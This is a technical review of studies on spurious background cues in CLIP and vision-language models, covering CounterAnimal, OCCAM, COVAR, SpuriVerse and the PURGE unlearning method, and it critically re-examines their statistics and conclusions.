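Naming the right cues helps in every case, but no version of PRISM matches the 38.7% that a linear classifier reaches on the original embeddings. That baseline is hard for PRISM with class prompts to match, because the classifier learns from 8,000 labelled images while PRISM trains on text alone. The right-hand column is a fairer comparison, and there PRISM makes the results worse.

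Mertia and colleagues suggest that the cause is an overlap between the two cues, whose text directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one would then leave part of the other behind. This is true if a method removes only one direction, but PRISM-mini's orthogonal projection removes all the named directions together, so no part of them remains even when they overlap.

A more plausible cause is that the class names also describe the scenes, since most of the published sentences call the vehicles "urban car" and "country car". One sentence for an urban car describes an SUV, which UrbanCars counts as a country car. With class prompts, unchanged CLIP scores exactly 50% overall, as would any classifier that ignored the car. Repeating the experiment with words such as "sedan" and "pickup" would be a fairer test of naming both cues.

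*FairerCLIP*, which needs a person to name the spurious attribute, also complicates the negative conclusion because it reached 58.1% with class prompts. A linear classifier on its transformed embeddings reached only 8.1%. Language can evidently help with two cues, but the result depends heavily on how the method uses it.

Mertia and colleagues propose to avoid naming cues altogether. Among all pairs of training images from different classes, 18.1% share a scene type or an object type. Among the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% do. Their method learns one matrix that pushes such pairs apart and pulls together images of the same class that lie far from each other. With *s*ᵢⱼ for the similarity of two transformed images, and *P* and *Q* for the two sets of pairs, the loss is

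$$
L=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}})+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in Q}\max(0,\,m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij})
$$

The two margins *m* stop training from moving a pair once it is far enough apart or close enough together. Like contrastive adapters, the method needs class labels but no group labels in training. Worst-group accuracy averages 81.2% over three runs with either kind of classifier. In a single-run ablation with the linear classifier, worst-group accuracy falls from 83.9% to 48.4% without the second term and to 6.5% without the first.

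An ordinary linear classifier does almost as well with a different encoder, DINOv3, which was trained without any text. It reaches 80.6% accuracy on the worst group. Adding the learned matrix raises this to 83.9%, which means two more images classified correctly if the group has 62.

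## Tests on natural photographs and on models that answer in text

Waterbirds and UrbanCars images are made by pasting objects onto scenes, so they cannot be used to measure how often backgrounds mislead CLIP in ordinary photographs. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied this with CounterAnimal, a dataset they built from unedited wildlife photographs. They concluded that CLIP models lose much of their accuracy when an animal appears against an unusual background, and that ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose less. Researchers in two 2025 studies have questioned how much of the loss comes from the background.

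### How one CLIP model chose the photographs

Wang and colleagues assembled the dataset in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed photographs with wrong labels, damaged pixels, several kinds of animal, or an animal that was mostly hidden or small.
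3. They labelled the remaining photographs by hand with one of 14 backgrounds, such as water, snow, grass or sky.
4. They classified the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using all 1,000 ImageNet class names. If accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they kept the animal. The background with the highest accuracy supplied its "easy" group and the one with the lowest its "hard" group.

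The result covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. These are five of the animals, with the accuracy of the CLIP model from the fourth step:

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | water | 93.6% | earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7% | sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% |
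| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | hand | 17.0% |

A "hard" background is therefore one on which a particular model did badly, and nobody counted how often, for example, polar bears stand on grass in LAION's photographs. Chance also affects which backgrounds count as hard. The average easy group has 159 photographs and the average hard group 132, so at 70% accuracy the difference between two such groups has a standard error of 5.4 points. A 5-point gap between the best and worst of several backgrounds is weak evidence by itself. Testing a second model on the same photographs doesn't solve this, because an oddly posed animal is difficult for most models. New photographs of the same animals on the same backgrounds would be a better check.

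### CLIP compared with ImageNet classifiers

All 21 CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard photographs. The model that had chosen the groups lost 30.2 points, and the others lost between 9.4 and 24.2. Fifteen ImageNet classifiers lost between 7.7 and 20.3. Since the ranges overlap, it helps to compare models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
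|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 matches VGG-11, an old convolutional network, but three other CLIP models with about 73% on the easy photographs reach only 48.7% to 53.2% on the hard ones. At higher accuracies, the ImageNet networks lead by 4.4 and 1.6 points on the hard photographs. (Larger CLIP models and filtered training data went with smaller drops.)

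The ImageNet networks have an advantage on this dataset, but part of it may come from how the data were selected. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier test sets because other researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, which can make CLIP look more robust than it is. They deliberately gave CounterAnimal the opposite bias to expose what CLIP has learned. ImageNet classifiers have also trained on labelled photographs of all 45 animals. The results justify answering "no" to the title of the dataset's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, but they don't justify the general claim that ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds.

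Wang and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations remain an open problem for CLIP and that its training objective gives no extra robustness over ordinary supervised training. For the second point they offer a theorem and an experiment. The theorem uses the linear model of Xue and colleagues. Let the animal's signal scatter around +1 or −1 with variance σ², and the background's around +μ or −μ with variance *s*². The two agree with probability *p*, which is close to 1. If μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2, then on images with a mismatched background, apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows,

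$$
\text{error}\ \ge\ 1-\Phi(\kappa),\qquad
\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2 s^2}}
$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ² = 1, *s*² = 0.25, μ = 2 and *p* almost 1, κ is −0.4 and CLIP misclassifies at least 66% of these images. If the background were only as strong as the animal (μ = 1), the same expression would give 31%, but the theorem excludes that case.

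The theorem shows that CLIP's loss does not protect against a background with a strong enough signal. It does not compare CLIP with a supervised model on the same data, but Xue and colleagues did, and they found an advantage for CLIP when captions are rich.

In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on nine kinds of object. Each kind had its own background colour in 80% of the training images, and they tested the model with other colours. Contrastive fine-tuning was no more robust than supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the colour. However, every caption followed a fixed template, so none was rich in Xue and colleagues' sense.

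Other evidence favours CLIP. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that zero-shot classification resists a dataset's spurious correlations better than a linear probe. That comparison keeps the image encoder fixed, whereas comparing CLIP with an ImageNet network changes the data, the labels and often the architecture.

### The same animals without their backgrounds

If the background causes the drop on hard photographs, removing the background should close the gap. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tests this with OCCAM, a method that needs no training. A segmentation model first divides the image into separate objects and background. For each object, OCCAM can paint everything else grey, crop the image to the object and enlarge the crop to the original size. An image encoder then processes each crop separately.

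OCCAM still has to select the crop that shows the relevant object. One rule uses an ensemble of classifiers' confidence in each crop. The other picks the crop where the classifier gives the correct class the highest probability. The second rule requires knowing the correct class in advance, so the researchers use it only to measure what good masks could achieve.

On artificial images, masks raise accuracy to 100% on UrbanCars and nearly 100% on Waterbirds. If those scores were calculated with the second rule, they are too high. For example, if there are two possible classes and each of an image's five crops independently has a 50% chance of favouring the correct one, at least one crop will favour it 97% of the time.

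Removing the backgrounds has much less effect on CounterAnimal. For a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, the gap between easy and hard photographs was still about 10 points, hardly different from the 9.4 points Wang and colleagues had measured on the full photographs. For a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, the gap was about 6 points, about a third smaller than the 9.4 points they had measured, although a different set-up could account for that.

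Something about the animals themselves must therefore differ between the groups. The table of examples suggests it could be their pose, which changes with the background in natural photographs. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying, while one in water is standing. A vulture in a tree has its wings folded, and a black swan on land shows its legs. Cutting out the animal preserves its pose. Imperfect masks could also leave some background around the edges, or a silhouette that reveals it, so the remaining gap doesn't measure only the animal's appearance.

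### Sorting the errors by image region

*Concept Regions Matter* takes a different approach and asks which part of each image led CLIP to its wrong answer. The method, Cluster-based Concept Importance or CCI, sorts the patches of an image into groups with similar embeddings. It then stops CLIP from attending to one group at a time, in every layer, and measures how far the similarity between image and text falls. With *s* for the original similarity and *s*ₖ for the similarity without group *k*, the importance of the group is

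$$
w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}
$$

The weights form a heat map. Researchers test such maps by deleting the pixels with the highest weights first and measuring how quickly accuracy falls. On ImageNet, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.18 for CCI and 0.25 for the best earlier method. A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster, so CCI is better at finding the pixels that most affect CLIP's accuracy.

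For every mistake, the researchers compared the heat map for the predicted class with outlines of the object from Grounded-SAM. They counted the mistake as background-driven if the map lay mainly on the background. For the others, GPT-4o judged whether the predicted and the correct class look alike. This is the result for CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal:

| Photographs | Misclassified | Background-driven share of the errors | Background-driven errors per 1,000 photographs |
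|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.1% | 6.2% | 20 |
| Hard | 46.6% | 7.3% | 34 |

The last column treats the published percentages as shares of the errors. There are 145 more errors per thousand on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, and only 14 of these are caused by the background. About 60% of all errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between classes that look alike. The researchers also name viewpoint and scale as causes, but for CounterAnimal they give examples, such as the flamingos' poses, rather than counts.

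This analysis probably underestimates the background's role. A heat map shows why an image resembles the predicted class, but the decision depends on the difference between two classes. In a photograph of a polar bear on grass, for example, the animal might add 0.20 to the similarity with "polar bear" and 0.19 to the similarity with "brown bear", while the grass adds 0.01 and 0.03. CLIP would then answer "brown bear", by 0.22 to 0.21, but would have been right without the grass. Because the animal contributes 86% of the "brown bear" score, CCI would attribute the error to the foreground. GPT-4o would call it a confusion of similar species, but such an error can also result from the background. Applying CCI to the difference between the two similarities would better separate background errors from foreground errors.

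### COVAR, a test with the same object on many backgrounds

The same paper introduces COVAR, a benchmark that changes one property of a picture at a time. It starts from 50 photographs for each of 33 ImageNet classes, which include airships and locomotives as well as animals. The image-editing model Emu2 places the object from each photograph against 20 backgrounds, such as beaches and kitchens, which produces 33,000 pictures. Each of these has 11 variants with a different scale, viewpoint, orientation, position or crop, for 396,000 pictures in all.

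Changing only the backgrounds of the original photographs lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points. Some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. The average drop is larger than the same type of model shows on CounterAnimal, although the paper argues that CounterAnimal exaggerates the role of backgrounds.

When Emu2 edits a picture, it may also change the object or leave traces that CLIP never saw in training, so some of the 23.8-point difference may not come from the new background. A fair control would have Emu2 redraw each object in front of its usual background. If accuracy stayed high on those pictures but fell on the ones with new backgrounds, the background would be the likely cause.

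### What survives of the original claim

Neither study disputes that CLIP models do worse on the hard photographs, but the explanation for the drop is less well supported. CounterAnimal's groups differ in pose and perhaps in other ways, so Wang and colleagues cannot attribute the whole drop to reliance on the background. The two challenges also don't prove that backgrounds matter little. Removing the background seems to have helped one of the two models somewhat, the heat maps can miss a background that changes the prediction when two classes score similarly, and the COVAR results suggest strong effects for some classes.

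The comparison with ImageNet networks has the same difficulty. If unusual poses cause part of the drop, an ImageNet network may do better because it trained on labelled photographs of each animal in many poses. Running both kinds of model on the cut-out animals would test this.

Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The dataset is still used to test background reliance. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's image representations, uses the photographs with usual backgrounds for training and those with unusual ones for testing. Any method that improves the test score could be helping with poses as much as with backgrounds.

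### Models that answer questions about images

Many newer systems connect an image encoder to a language model and answer questions in text. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal with 20 candidate classes per photograph. Accuracy was 8.3 and 10.0 points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, a smaller drop than for most CLIP models. But accuracy on the easy photographs was only 48.0% and 40.1%, so LLaVA-1.5 lost about 25% of its correct answers, compared with 18% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The comparison is also uneven, because the published CLIP scores are identical to those for 1,000 candidate classes.

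Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious cues in the mistakes that such a model makes on ordinary questions. They collected their cases as follows:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then proposed cues that might have misled it, which left 1,717 cases. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these.
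3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. In one example the question is about the weather, the sun is shining and someone holds an umbrella.
4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew ten pictures of each scene, and people checked them.
5. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

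This left 124 cases, each with one real photograph and ten generated pictures that contain the cue. The last step is a weaker filter than the human review, because 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. A model with a 50% chance of getting each picture right, with or without the cue, would pass by luck 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models would pass in about a third of cases.

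The cases cover more than this report's definition of a spurious feature. In the largest category, with 37% of the cases, the model relies on the most eye-catching thing in the picture. Another category covers things that look alike, such as a mannequin and a person. A third of the cases involve objects that often occur together, which is the closest match to the water behind a waterbird.

Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier:

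| Model | Real photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best score on the real photographs, 37.9%, is below random guessing. Much of this is due to how the questions were selected, as in CounterAnimal. GPT-4o had already failed all of these questions, so its low score was certain, and questions with one very plausible wrong answer will mislead other models too. The generated pictures are a fairer test for o3 and o4-mini, which were not used to choose them. Both models still score more than 30 points lower on these pictures than on ordinary questions.

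When the researchers told the models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, accuracy on the real photographs rose by 26 points for GPT-4o and by about 14 for Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by 2 points at most. Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 9 points but did not improve the other two models.

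### Does training on some cues help with others?

Yang, Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 70% of the cues, used 10% for validation and tested on the other 20%, so that no test cue appeared in training. Each cell shows accuracy on real photographs with unseen cues, then accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6%, 73.4% | 35.2%, 81.2% |
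| Ordinary questions | 48.8%, 71.2% | 34.4%, 79.8% |
| Real photographs with cues | 59.2%, 66.5% | 45.6%, 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0%, 56.8% | 78.4%, 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2%, 64.7% | 64.8%, 74.5% |

Training on some cues helps with others. The gains of 38 and 43 points are far too large to be due to chance, even though each test set has only about 25 photographs. Training on ordinary questions doesn't produce these gains.

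It is less certain what the models learned. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that they learned to take in the whole scene instead of following a shortcut. But the cue suggests a wrong answer in every training picture that has one, so a model could also do well by learning to distrust the most obvious answer. Such a model would do worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and both models lost 14 to 17 points on those questions. Also training on the pictures without the cue would discourage this rule, because the same questions would then appear without a false hint.

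Qwen2.5-VL-7B gains 43 points on misleading questions and loses 14 on the others, so its overall accuracy improves only if more than about a quarter of all questions are misleading. With the mixed training data, the threshold is still 18%. The confirmed cases make up 0.2% of the source benchmarks. The true share must be higher, since the search covered only GPT-4o's mistakes, but GPT-4o got only a fifth of the questions wrong for any reason.

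### Unlearning the link between object and background

Yang, Lee and colleagues trained models to give the right answer. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead trains them to stop giving a wrong one. The method, PURGE, uses questions such as "Is there a boat in the image?" and divides the training images into a retain set, on which the model should keep its answers, and a forget set, on which it should give up an answer. The paper tests three ways of choosing them:

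| Version | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| PURGE-D | The object with its background masked out | The background with the object masked out |
| PURGE-H | Images on which the model answers correctly | Images on which it answers wrongly |
| PURGE-M | Object present, cue absent | Object absent, cue present |

PURGE-M uses GPT-4 to list nine cues, which are things that often appear with an object, such as water with boats. An object detector finds the cues in the images, and the method keeps the one that changes the model's answers most. In this example, it puts photographs of boats on land in the retain set and photographs of water without boats in the forget set. A second detector found the cue without the object in about 92% of a sample from the forget set.

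The objective is *L*_retain + λ *L*_forget. In the most successful version, negative preference optimization (NPO), it is

$$
L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\log P_\theta(y_r)+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\log\left(1+\rho^{\,\beta}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{P_\theta(y_f)}{P_{\theta_0}(y_f)}
$$

Here *y*_r is the correct answer on a retain image, *y*_f is the answer to forget, and θ₀ is the original model. The second term falls as the model becomes less likely than θ₀ to give *y*_f. Its slope with respect to log *P*_θ(*y*_f) is 2λρ^β/(1 + ρ^β), which equals λ at the start. Gradient ascent, a simpler alternative, keeps the slope at λ and can damage the model by continuing to lower the probability of an answer it already almost never gives. NPO reduces the slope as ρ shrinks, but only slowly at the paper's setting of β = 0.1, where the slope is still 0.67λ when the probability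 has fallen to a thousandth of its original value.

The researchers applied PURGE to LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, using about 16,000 COCO images for each method. They kept the image encoder frozen and trained a small set of weights added to the language model. In the first two models, they also trained the layer that passes image features to the language model. Because the encoder is frozen, if it mixes the features of a boat with those of the surrounding water, training can only change how the language model uses the mixed features.

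### Worst-group accuracy for free text

Free text has no fixed list of classes, so the researchers reduce each answer to "yes" or "no", ignoring capitals and punctuation. Whether the object is present (*o*) and whether the cue is present (*c*) define four groups, and

$$
\text{WGA}=\min_{o,\,c}\ \Pr\left(\text{answer matches } o \mid o,\,c\right)
$$

The correct answer is "yes" in the two groups with the object and "no" in the other two. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0%, and guessing gives 50%. The definition only works for questions with such a simple answer. It cannot score a free description of a picture. These are the results on held-out images for PURGE-M with NPO:

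| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 77.5% | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 82.9% | 46.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 77.2% | 47.5% | 59.2% |

The worst-group gains range from 12 to 28 points, but none of the models ends up far above guessing. In a breakdown on training images, the worst scores are nearly the same, and all of them are for images that contain the cue but not the object. After training, the models therefore still wrongly detect the object in roughly 40% of such images. In a separate test on this kind of image, the rate fell from 56% to 20%, and the paper does not explain why the two results differ.

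It is also unclear how much unlearning contributes. When a model can only answer "yes" or "no", making "yes" less likely on a picture without a boat is almost the same as teaching it to answer "no". The text-answering models in the comparison are the originals. None was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same 16,000 images and their correct answers, though such a model might do just as well.

POPE, another test, also consists of yes/no questions about objects. Its adversarial questions concern absent objects that often appear with the things in the picture. The published accuracy, recall and share of "yes" answers make it possible to calculate how often LLaVA-1.6-7B wrongly reports an absent object:

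| POPE questions | Present objects found, before | After | Absent objects reported, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.5% | 96.2% | 20% | 0% |
| Popular | 54.4% | 94.6% | 14% | 3% |
| Adversarial | 55.2% | 91.7% | 0% | 6% |

The original model makes no false reports on the adversarial questions, which should provoke the most, and this is hard to reconcile with the 32% above. All three original models also score highest on these questions, which are supposed to be the hardest. The baseline measurements may contain an error. If the figures are right, LLaVA improves on the adversarial questions only by finding more of the objects that are present, and its false reports increase.

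The captioning results are better evidence that the training carries over to free text, since PURGE trains only on yes/no questions. The share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 41.2% to 11.3% for LLaVA and from 32.4% to 9.6% for Qwen3-VL. Shorter captions would also lower this share, so the result should be checked against how many of the objects in each image are still mentioned.

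On three benchmarks, PURGE changed fewer than 1% of LLaVA's answers from right to wrong, so it seems to avoid the large losses that Yang, Lee and colleagues found. But all three benchmarks test for hallucination or spurious cues, while Yang, Lee and colleagues measured their losses on ordinary questions.

The researchers also tested PURGE on Waterbirds with CLIP ResNet-50, where it needs background labels to form the sets. PURGE-M reached 79.6% worst-group accuracy and 90.9% average accuracy. The researchers call this the best worst-group score among the methods they compare, but they omit contrastive adapters and Project-Probe-Aggregate, which both reach about 84% with the same encoder. Every Waterbirds image contains a bird, so the idea of an absent object doesn't apply. Each image keeps its correct class label, and lowering the probability of that label on a forget image would teach CLIP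 a wrong answer. The paper's description of the procedure doesn't explain how PURGE avoids this.
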